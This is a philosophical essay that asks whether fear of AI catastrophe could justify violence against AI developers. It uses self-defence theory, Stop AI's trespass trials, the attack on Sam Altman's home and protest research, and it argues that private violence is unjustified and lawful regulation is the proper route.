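Some opponents of AI companies describe the danger as if it were immediate. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, the AI researcher David Krueger, calling for strictly non-violent direct action, says that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". The comparison captures the lack of consent well but gets the timing wrong, because a gunman can kill at once, whereas the companies have not yet built the system Krueger fears.

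One could object that the harm need not be imminent, as long as the attack is. In *Self-Defense and Imminence* (2015), Uwe Steinhoff gives the example of a painless ray gun that kills its victim ten years after it hits him. A man about to fire it is about to attack, even though the death is a decade away. Launching a superintelligence might be similar, if the launch took an afternoon and the deaths followed years later.

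This is a good point, but it would apply only to someone about to launch such a system, not to a company training one of today's models, which even Hubinger considers low-risk. Steinhoff also shares an assumption he finds in German law, that an attack is imminent only if the attacker has shown an intention to attack immediately. A developer who launches a system in the hope of curing cancer has shown no such intention.

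### What the condition is for

Whether the imminence condition should apply to such an unusual danger depends on what the condition is for. The simplest view is that imminence is a proxy for necessity. If an attack is months away, the intended victim can usually leave, call the police or go to court, so he doesn't need to use force. People who feel threatened by AI also have alternatives to force. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI and asked for a freeze on frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They may well lose, as the opponents of CERN's collider did, but a legislature could still act.

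The lack of imminence is therefore strong evidence that force is unnecessary against remote and uncertain threats. But it is a weak objection in its own right, because imminence is a proxy for necessity and doesn't matter once we can assess necessity directly. If someone could prove that only force would prevent a catastrophe, pointing out that distant catastrophes can usually be prevented in other ways would not refute them.

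Kimberly Ferzan thinks the deeper purpose of imminence is to show that an aggressor has begun to act. She uses an example of Larry Alexander's, which Allhoff quotes. A man is having an affair with the wife of a jealous friend who is always armed and quick on the draw. The man is sure that she will eventually confess and that her husband will then kill him. Ferzan thinks he may not shoot the husband now, because self-defence is a response to aggression, and the husband has not attacked anyone, has made no plans to and doesn't even know about the affair.

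AI developers don't mean to kill anybody either, so on Ferzan's view a defender has no aggression to respond to. But unlike the husband, they know about the danger and add to it every working day. If the catastrophe came by accident, there might be no aggression even one second beforehand, just as the careful driver is no aggressor when her car goes out of control. Ferzan's rationale would then count against force at the last second as much as it does today, because it depends on the developers' lack of hostile intent and timing adds little.

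The philosopher Whitley Kaufman connects the imminence condition with the state's claim to a monopoly on force. Citizens give up private violence in return for public protection, and may use force themselves only when that protection can't reach them in time. Police can't stop a punch already on its way, but governments have had years to consider AI and can still regulate, license or ban it.

One could object that governments have time to act but are wasting it. A woman can make the same complaint when the police refuse to arrest her violent husband, and it deserves sympathy. But those police are failing to enforce a law that nearly everyone accepts, whereas a government that declines to ban frontier AI has made a political decision, perhaps a terrible one, about a disputed risk. Anyone who attacked a developer in response would be overruling his fellow citizens, including the many who share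 his fears but reject violence.

Kaufman's rationale is weaker for people in other countries. A farmer in Malawi never gave up his right to use force in return for protection by the United States Congress, and he cannot vote in its elections. Still, a private attacker in San Francisco has even less authority than Congress to act for that farmer, since nobody elected the attacker.

Requiring imminence can also guard against mistaken predictions, and this is the rationale that applies most strongly to AI. Someone who sees an axe coming down is unlikely to be mistaken about the threat, but someone who predicts what a company's technology will do in eight years has to be right about the science, the company, its competitors and how governments will respond.

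People make mistakes even about attacks they think are seconds away. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz, who had previously been mugged, shot four black teenagers on the New York subway after they approached him and asked for money. A jury acquitted him of everything except having an unlicensed handgun, and Americans still argue about whether he was in danger. If a rule also allowed force against distant threats, people would make the kind of error his critics accuse him of far more often, and nobody could correct it by waiting a moment to see what happened.

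The number of people making the judgement also matters. Suppose 1,000 people sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that only violence can prevent it. On average, ten will reach that conclusion, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If people were allowed to act on their own judgement, the decision would in practice be left to whoever had judged worst.

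### The case for dropping the condition

Allhoff thinks the law should drop the imminence requirement. He argues that when force is necessary, nothing else can save the victim, so also requiring imminence means telling her to wait to be killed.

*State v. Norman* shows how harsh the imminence condition can be. Judy Norman's husband had beaten and burned her for years and forced her into prostitution. When the police came, she was too afraid of him to file a complaint. One night in 1985, while he slept, she took their grandchild to a neighbour's house, came back with a pistol and shot him. A jury convicted her of manslaughter. She appealed because the trial judge had not let the jury consider self-defence, but the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. It held that her sleeping husband posed no imminent threat and that she had had "ample time and opportunity" to stop the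 abuse in other ways.

Many people find this decision cruel. A woman who is much weaker than her husband may have no chance against him once he is awake, so a rule that makes her wait for the next attack may leave her with no defence. Courts have since become more sympathetic. In 1996, for example, the California Supreme Court held that jurors should consider a history of abuse when deciding whether a woman's fear was reasonable. But as Allhoff points out, such rulings change how courts judge her belief that an attack is imminent without removing the requirement that she believe it.

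Allhoff argues that courts could have decided these cases without mentioning imminence. Ha never went to the police, which was enough to show that he didn't need to shoot anyone. In a Nebraska case, a prisoner named Schroeder stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to rape him. Schroeder had once asked for a transfer and got no answer, but Allhoff thinks he still had to tell the warden about the new threat. Allhoff finds Norman the hardest case. He thinks the main obstacle to her claim is the intuition that she could have left, and he is not sure that she should have lost.

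Allhoff uses invented cases because no real case cleanly separates the two conditions. In one, Carl is repairing the outside of a space station when his colleague Denise, who has vowed to kill him, moves to disconnect his tether. If she succeeds, he will drift away, and his suit will keep him alive for two days. Carl has a pistol, and Allhoff thinks he is permitted to shoot Denise even though his death is not imminent. Almost everyone will agree, but Steinhoff could do so without giving up the imminence condition, because Denise's attack is imminent even if Carl's death isn't.

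Another of Allhoff's examples is much closer to the AI case. A country learns that a terrorist camp in remote mountains is training young recruits who will live quietly in America for about a decade and then begin killing people. The camp will disband tomorrow, but a drone could destroy it tonight. Allhoff would permit the strike if it were the only way to prevent the deaths. He would also let the man in Ferzan's example shoot the jealous husband if the man had no other way to stay alive.

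An opponent of AI could use this reasoning to make a serious argument. The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come years before it happens, so people who wait until the threat is imminent may wait too long. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, events may move too fast for anyone to intervene, and a superintelligence may give no sign of hostility until nobody can stop it. Replying that developers mean well would not be enough, since Allhoff would permit force against a husband who has done nothing wrong.

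Allhoff's argument would justify violence against a developer, however, only if several further conditions were met. In his examples, the victims will certainly die if nobody acts, while even most of the alarmed insiders think that AI will probably not kill everyone. The violence would also have to prevent the catastrophe rather than just move the work elsewhere. There would have to be no other way to prevent it, because Allhoff keeps the full necessity condition and applies it strictly. He expects a frightened prisoner to ask the warden for help a second time, so he would hardly excuse someone who attacked a researcher while a lawsuit against her employer was still pending.

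The opponent could reply that certainty isn't needed when everyone's life is at stake. This reply appeals to the lesser evil, which differs from Allhoff's argument about a victim who is "assuredly dead" unless he acts. The appeal works only if violence would lower the risk, and the size of the danger doesn't show that it would.

Norman's case doesn't help the opponent of AI much either, even for those who think she should have gone free. She had years of evidence about what her husband would do when he woke up, she was defending herself against the man who had tortured her, and the authorities had already failed to protect her. We can relax the imminence condition for someone in her position without relaxing it for strangers who disagree about a forecast. The opponent can't rely on the more generous approach to reasonable fear either. Courts consider a woman's history of abuse because it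 helps her predict the next attack, and reading frightening essays doesn't give anyone comparable knowledge of what a company will do.

Allhoff also admits that there is a good practical argument for keeping imminence in the law, because real cases of necessity without imminence may be "a philosophical fiction", though he still worries about the rare genuine case. But the people who apply the law can't stipulate that their predictions are correct, and confident people disagree completely about AI. Governments have also shown how easily the condition stretches. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to modern enemies, and the Obama administration later called for a "broader concept of imminence" to justify killing a suspected terrorist in Yemen. Allhoff complains that such language makes the word meaningless, and he would prefer to drop the condition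 openly. But both episodes are also a warning that people with weapons will use force more freely once the limit is negotiable.

### A threat that changes the rules

Steinhoff thinks an imminent attack changes how much force a defender may use, so necessity means something different before an attack than during it. He therefore rejects the idea that imminence is just a proxy for necessity.

Suppose a woman is sure to survive an attack if she shoots the attacker, but has only a 99% chance if she uses a taser. Steinhoff argues that if the attacker is to blame, necessity does not require her to use the taser, even though it is milder and nearly as safe, because it would be unfair to make an innocent person accept even a 1% risk of death for the attacker's benefit. If he attacked her like this every day for a year and she always used the taser, she would have a 97% chance of dying within the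 year, while he would only have received repeated shocks.

Steinhoff thinks it is fair to give defenders this much freedom to put their own safety first only when an attack is under way or about to begin. He allows some force against other threats, but only under a separate, stricter justification that he calls a "justifying defensive emergency", after German law. It gives the defender less of this freedom. If he does something extremely harmful, his target may fight back, which a culpable attacker may not do against a proper defence.

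On this account, an attack on an AI researcher would not count as self-defence. The attacker could not claim to have chosen the surest method, as the woman with the gun can, and the researcher would be entitled to resist him. Most people who saw such an attack would agree that the researcher was the one defending herself.

Seth Lazar does not accept the generous rule on which Steinhoff's account depends, because he finds it implausible to ignore an attacker's interests so completely. If Lazar is right, an imminent attack makes less difference to what a defender may do, and imminence looks more like a proxy. That would reopen the question for the captive whose kidnapper will kill him in a month. It would do little to justify attacking a developer, because the strict rule would then apply in every case, including that one.

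### A necessity plea in San Francisco

No court has had to decide whether the threat from AI can justify violence. But one has tried a woman who broke the law nonviolently and hoped to use the necessity defence, which claims that a crime was committed to prevent a greater harm. (This defence is distinct from the necessity condition, which limits defensive force.) California's standard jury instructions make imminence part of the defence by requiring that the defendant acted in an emergency. She must also have had no adequate legal alternative, and must not have created a greater danger than the one she avoided.

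On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher in her late sixties, was among those who refused. Prosecutors brought four charges against her, none of which alleged that she had hurt anyone: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

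Stop AI had planned to use the necessity defence before. When it announced an earlier trial of two other members, it said the plea meant that "our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue the same for her and subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her trial would probably last ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if he didn't.

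In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds, according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she was due to serve from 14 August, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

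It is unclear how the judge ruled on the necessity defence, or why. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions the defence. The jury may have heard at least part of the argument, since the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, and ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

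But a judge can let a jury hear about a danger without letting it acquit on grounds of necessity. In an animal-rights case described in Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court rejected the necessity defense but held that the activist should have been allowed to argue that he honestly believed he had one. Such a mistake can show that a defendant lacked the intent that some crimes require, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn. Russell's evidence might have served a similar purpose. Kaufmyn's conviction therefore doesn't show what any court thinks about the size of the risk from AI.

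Kaufmyn would have had trouble showing that there was an emergency. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, she said there was "a credible risk of human extinction" within one to three years, which is much sooner than most forecasts but still far from immediate. She described a remote and uncertain threat when she said from jail, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, that AI systems "will eventually take control and, ultimately, may kill all of us". She also mentioned harms she believes AI is already causing, such as surveillance and suicides. These are easier to call urgent, but much harder to prevent by locking a door.

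She would also have had trouble showing that she had no legal alternatives. After the sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", a view Kaufman would share.

### What happened in two climate trials

Climate activists have also pleaded necessity, and judges in Washington State have disagreed about it. In 2014 five protesters blocked an oil train in a rail yard in Everett. At their 2016 trial, the judge let experts testify about climate change but then refused to let the jury consider necessity, because he thought the protesters had reasonable legal alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing the train.

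Also in 2016, Ken Ward cut his way into a pipeline site in Washington and closed a valve to stop the flow of Canadian oil. His trial judge refused to allow the defence, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In 2019 an appeal court overturned the conviction. Ward had offered evidence that decades of lawful campaigning had failed, and the court held that the jury should have decided whether he still had a reasonable legal alternative.

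Ward's case shows that a court can let a jury hear a necessity defence even when the danger is slow, though the appeal court did not rule that Ward was justified. Unlike California's version of the defence, Washington's doesn't expressly require an emergency. Ward could also point to decades of measured warming and to damage that had already begun, whereas a defendant citing AI risk has expert witnesses who disagree about whether the catastrophe will ever happen.

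All these defendants broke the law without attacking anyone, and the defence was still difficult to use. It would be far harder for someone who had injured a person, because the defence depends on weighing the harm done against the harm avoided, and an injury is harder to outweigh than a locked door or a closed valve. Peaceful lawbreakers also leave the final decision to other people. Kaufmyn waited for the police, argued her case before a jury and said that she was "willing to accept the consequences". She was trying to persuade the public to stop the companies, whereas someone who attacked a developer would be trying to settle the matter without the public.

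## Why necessity and proportionality also rule out private violence

Nobody has good reason to think that violence against AI companies would make extinction less likely. Opponents of AI regulation sometimes assume that it would when they argue that people who fear extinction can't really believe AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, because they would be attacking AI companies if they did.

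### The arithmetic behind the challenge

With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by only one in a million would save

0.000001 × 8.2 billion = 8,200 lives

in expectation. An attack that killed one person and had this effect would therefore seem to save thousands of lives at the cost of one.

The sum takes for granted that the attack lowers the risk. Suppose it has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 90% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then

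0.1 × 8,200 − 0.9 × 8,200 = −6,560

In other words, the attack causes 6,560 deaths in expectation, besides that of its immediate victim. Multiplying by the world's population magnifies the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success. High stakes therefore don't give anyone a reason to act until he knows whether the act would help.

Private violence would probably make things worse. Politicians who might have restrained the AI companies would keep away from anyone they associated with the attackers. The companies could cite security as a reason to shut out independent evaluators and distrust employees who raise concerns. No worldwide limit on AI can work without China's government, which would be unlikely to negotiate over a demand it associated with terrorism. Some of these predictions may be wrong, but an attacker would need good evidence that the benefits of violence would outweigh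 these harms.

No private person could have that evidence. Insiders' estimates of the total risk differ by tens of percentage points, so nobody could detect a change of one in a million or tell whether the risk had risen or fallen.

The same calculation would also justify violence by anyone with a frightening theory. Someone who thought a campaigner was going to delay a cure for ageing by one day could count 170,000 deaths and use that figure to justify attacking him. In the United States, opponents of abortion who believed they were preventing murders have bombed clinics and killed doctors. A prediction that the world will end yields 8,200 expected deaths even if its chance of being true is only one in a million. If such calculations were enough to justify violence, all these people could justifiably attack one another.

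### Whether force could avert the danger

The necessity condition forbids force when a less harmful means of averting the threat is available. Often no means is certain to work, so a defender has to compare their chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has a 90% chance of surviving a murderous attack if he kills the attacker and a 10% chance if he breaks the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary, because it adds 80 percentage points to his chance of survival. If breaking the arm gave him a 70% chance, killing would add only 20 points, and it might well violate the condition. (Steinhoff would let the defender choose the surest method, but only against an attack that is under way or about to begin.)

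The greater harm must therefore be judged by how much extra safety it brings. An attack on an AI developer would add no identifiable safety. Several American companies build frontier models, Chinese companies are not far behind, and thousands of researchers know the methods. If a chief executive died, the board would appoint another, and if a company closed, its staff and chips would go to its rivals.

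If a company closed voluntarily, it might change minds at other companies, but if it closed because someone had attacked it, the others would mainly hire more guards. The prisoner facing a firing squad can escape by shooting one rifleman because the rest will run away, but police and governments protect AI companies.

A short delay, which an opponent of AI might still think worth having, only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to make the technology safer or to agree on limits. An attack would weaken the position of the safety researchers, evaluators and officials who would do that work.

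Some philosophers think that a victim may fight back even when doing so can't save him. In one example, a gang has surrounded Wayne and will certainly kill him, but he has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them first. It seems harsh to say he must submit because shooting is pointless. Those who think he may shoot say he can still defend his honour, or protest against the wrong the gang is doing him.

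This doesn't help someone who has despaired about AI. Wayne knows that the gang means to kill him and that he is about to die. He also doesn't make anyone else worse off, whereas an attack on a developer might raise the risk for everyone. And people can protest against AI companies without hurting anybody, as thousands have.

### Whether milder means remain

Opponents of frontier AI can lobby legislators, support treaties, sue, march, strike, resign from AI companies and persuade their neighbours. In the United States, most people already agree with them that AI is developing too quickly.

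A frustrated campaigner may object that he can't pass a law by himself. The necessity condition does cover only options the defender actually has, so someone who doesn't know karate doesn't have to try to disarm a murderer with a karate chop. But the campaigner can't stop AI development by violence either. He should compare what he could add to a lawful campaign with what he could add by an attack, and an attack would probably set the campaign back. Even if a lawful campaign is unlikely to succeed, it can still be the better choice as long as violence is no more likely to work.

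He must also consider other ways of doing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two runaway trolleys, each heading for five people, and a bystander who has time to divert only one. She can send the first down an empty track, but diverting the second would kill a workman. She should obviously divert the first, although killing the workman is the only way to save the second five. If that is right, it is wrong to save lives in a harmful way when one could save as many harmlessly. A person willing to sacrifice his freedom for strangers could instead work for decades and give much of his salary to charities that prevent malaria, which would save many lives with far more certainty.

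People also cannot claim that violence is necessary if they eliminated the alternatives themselves. If a man destroys his taser during an attack, so that only his gun is left, it is doubtful that killing the attacker counts as necessary. Likewise, if violence by some opponents of AI made legislators stop listening, those opponents could hardly cite the legislators' refusal to listen as a reason for more violence.

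### Harm to bystanders

McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable to defensive harm, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to anyone else. Suppose a man can save himself from an attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a passer-by. He may do more harm to the attacker than the attacker threatens to do to him, but he may injure the passer-by only if the good he achieves is considerably greater than her injury.

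Since nobody can show that a particular AI employee is liable to defensive harm, an attacker would have to meet the wide standard for the employee as well as for her children, her neighbours, security guards and firefighters. The attack would put them all in real and immediate danger, and his only justification would be the hope of changing a disputed probability. That isn't enough, just as a surgeon's hope for a cure doesn't justify a dangerous operation without evidence that the operation works.

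Declaring all the employees liable would make the argument worse. The philosopher Frances Kamm reasons that if each of several attackers is liable to be killed, killing each one is proportionate considered separately, and adding the deaths together can't make them disproportionate. A defender could then kill any number of them. Many philosophers find this unacceptable when the attackers aren't fully to blame. A principle that allowed someone to kill one AI employee for a tiny contribution to the danger would allow him to kill thousands, which is a good reason to reject it.

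### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the authorities claim he had come to kill Altman, had written about AI's danger to humanity, and feared that human extinction was near.

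He faces two federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The district attorney had said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness and that the defendant "understood what he believed his mission to be".

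If his lawyer is right, we can learn little from the case about what believing high estimates leads people to do. Some commentators nevertheless blamed the movement against AI and called the accused man an activist of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". According to the statement, he had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Stop AI, which rejects violence against property as well as people, also condemned the attack.

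PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The argument is convenient for a campaign group, but it is plausible, since PauseAI's moderators noticed the ambiguous message and responded to it. Asking people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone, in case somebody reacts violently, would deprive the public of a warning that may be true and leave those already afraid to hear about the danger from people less careful than PauseAI. Those who give the warning can reasonably be expected to say how uncertain it is and to reject violence whenever the subject comes up.

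### What research on protest has found

Many people who fear AI argue that violence backfires. The evidence mostly supports them, though it is less tidy than they sometimes suggest.

Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of experiments in which people read about violent or non-violent protests and then said how much they supported the protesters' cause. Non-violent protest increased support by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), so the average person who read about it was more supportive than about 60% of the comparison group. For violent protest, the effect was d = −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may have slightly reduced support, slightly increased it or made no difference. Protesters who chose violence gave up the support that peaceful protest would have won, though this doesn't prove that violence reduces support.

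These experiments measured sympathy, but a violent group might get its way through fear, so studies of real campaigns answer this objection better. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. In a 2006 study of 28 terrorist groups, Max Abrahms found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. But the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied sought to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede, which is very different from regulating an industry. Some may also have turned violent because their situation was already hopeless, in which case violence didn't cause their failure.

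Omar Wasow's 2020 study of ordinary politics in the American civil rights era found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by roughly two percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but is not itself political. The results suggest that the violence of April 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's election. However, Ryan Enos and colleagues found in 2019 that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot.

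However, a riot by thousands of people with a shared grievance is hardly comparable to one man's attack on a house, and none of these studies suggests that attacking scientists or executives would make their technology safer. Sceptics point out that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works. Even if that has distorted the results, an attacker would need positive evidence that violence helps, not just a suspicion that journals have suppressed it.

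### If violence did work

Some people find these arguments disturbing because they seem to leave out what matters most. If the only objection to murder is that it wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, then murder would be fine if it did, and anyone who thought he had a more effective plan could ignore the objection.

Rights give a firmer basis for the prohibition. A researcher's right not to be killed doesn't depend on whether her death would be useful, and only a lesser-evil justification can override it. An attack meant to frighten other researchers into stopping is even harder to justify because it would harm the victim as a means, which many philosophers think is worse than harming someone as a side effect. When the engineer diverts the trolley, by contrast, the workman's death is a side effect, since it does nothing to save the five.

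Few rights theorists think such rights are absolute. If killing one innocent person were certain to save 8.2 billion, and nothing else could, many would reluctantly permit it, so the facts still matter in extreme cases. But an exception for someone who knows he will save everyone does not cover someone who merely believes it. Nearly everyone who has concluded that he had to kill someone to save the world has been wrong. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should treat it as strong evidence that he has made a mistake, and tell someone he trusts before doing anything else.

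Another answer is that a private attacker has no authority to act for the people he claims to defend. Several philosophers hold that we may not defend people who validly refuse our help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and a rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose that saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not. If four of the five refuse a rescue that kills the bystander, then on one view the rescuer may not count their lives as a reason to use the grenade, and saving the fifth person alone would not justify using it.

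Someone who attacked a developer on behalf of humanity would have asked almost none of its 8.2 billion people for their consent. That alone doesn't settle the matter, because even 1% of humanity is 82 million people, and critics of requiring consent think it gives those who refuse too much power over those who want to be saved. But the attack might also raise the risk of extinction for everyone. The attacker would then be imposing a risk of mass death on people who had not consented, which is what he accuses the developers of doing.

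One difficulty for this answer is that most of us admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, although nobody had elected them. But Hitler was deliberately murdering millions of people at the time, and had abolished the elections, courts and newspapers through which Germans might have stopped him. Someone in a democracy who fears AI can still use all three.

### What states may do

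Many people who reject private violence want governments to use force if necessary. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, wrote in *Time* that countries should agree to stop large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing a way to enforce an international agreement, though some critics treated it as a call for terrorism. The difference between the two is important, even though a missile does more damage than a petrol bomb.

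When the law works well, people can predict when it will use force and avoid it. A legislature announces what it forbids, a few public bodies enforce the rule, and an executive who doesn't want to go to prison can obey it. Private violence can come from anyone at any time, and its targets can't make themselves safe by following a rule because each attacker applies his own.

Predictable force can still be unjust, and states have often used it to silence people trying to hold them to account. Some rebels have had a better claim to uphold the law than their rulers, as Parliament's supporters said when they fought Charles I in the 1640s. Their example shows that a government's force also needs a justification, but it does not support an individual acting on a forecast, because Parliament was an established assembly that could claim to speak for others.

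A government needs much weaker evidence to justify regulating people than to justify hurting them. It can set a speed limit outside a school without proving that a particular driver would have killed a child. A legislature that thinks there is a real chance of catastrophe may likewise require licences, inspections and independent tests, or prohibit the development of superintelligence, without showing that any developer is liable to defensive harm. It should make the rule openly, explain the evidence, apply the rule to government and private laboratories alike, let companies challenge it in court, and review it as the evidence changes. If a company disobeys, officials should begin with orders and fines, and then seize equipment or prosecute. Police should use force only against people who resist, and only as much as necessary.

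Force between countries must meet stricter conditions. The United Nations Charter allows it only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Some historians think the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger weapons programme in secret, so states can also misjudge whether violence will reduce a danger.

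Proportionality would be especially hard to satisfy against a country with nuclear weapons. Suppose that destroying a data centre there would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving 8.2 million lives in expectation, but would carry a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected deaths from the war would be ten million, so the strike would be expected to do more harm than good.

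A treaty with inspections could make such a strike unnecessary. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do, partly because most governments accepted a treaty and let inspectors in. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so inspectors could count the chips. But algorithms are far easier to copy than uranium, and if researchers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips, inspectors will find it harder to detect a hidden project. Governments that want to rely on inspections therefore have a reason to agree on them soon.
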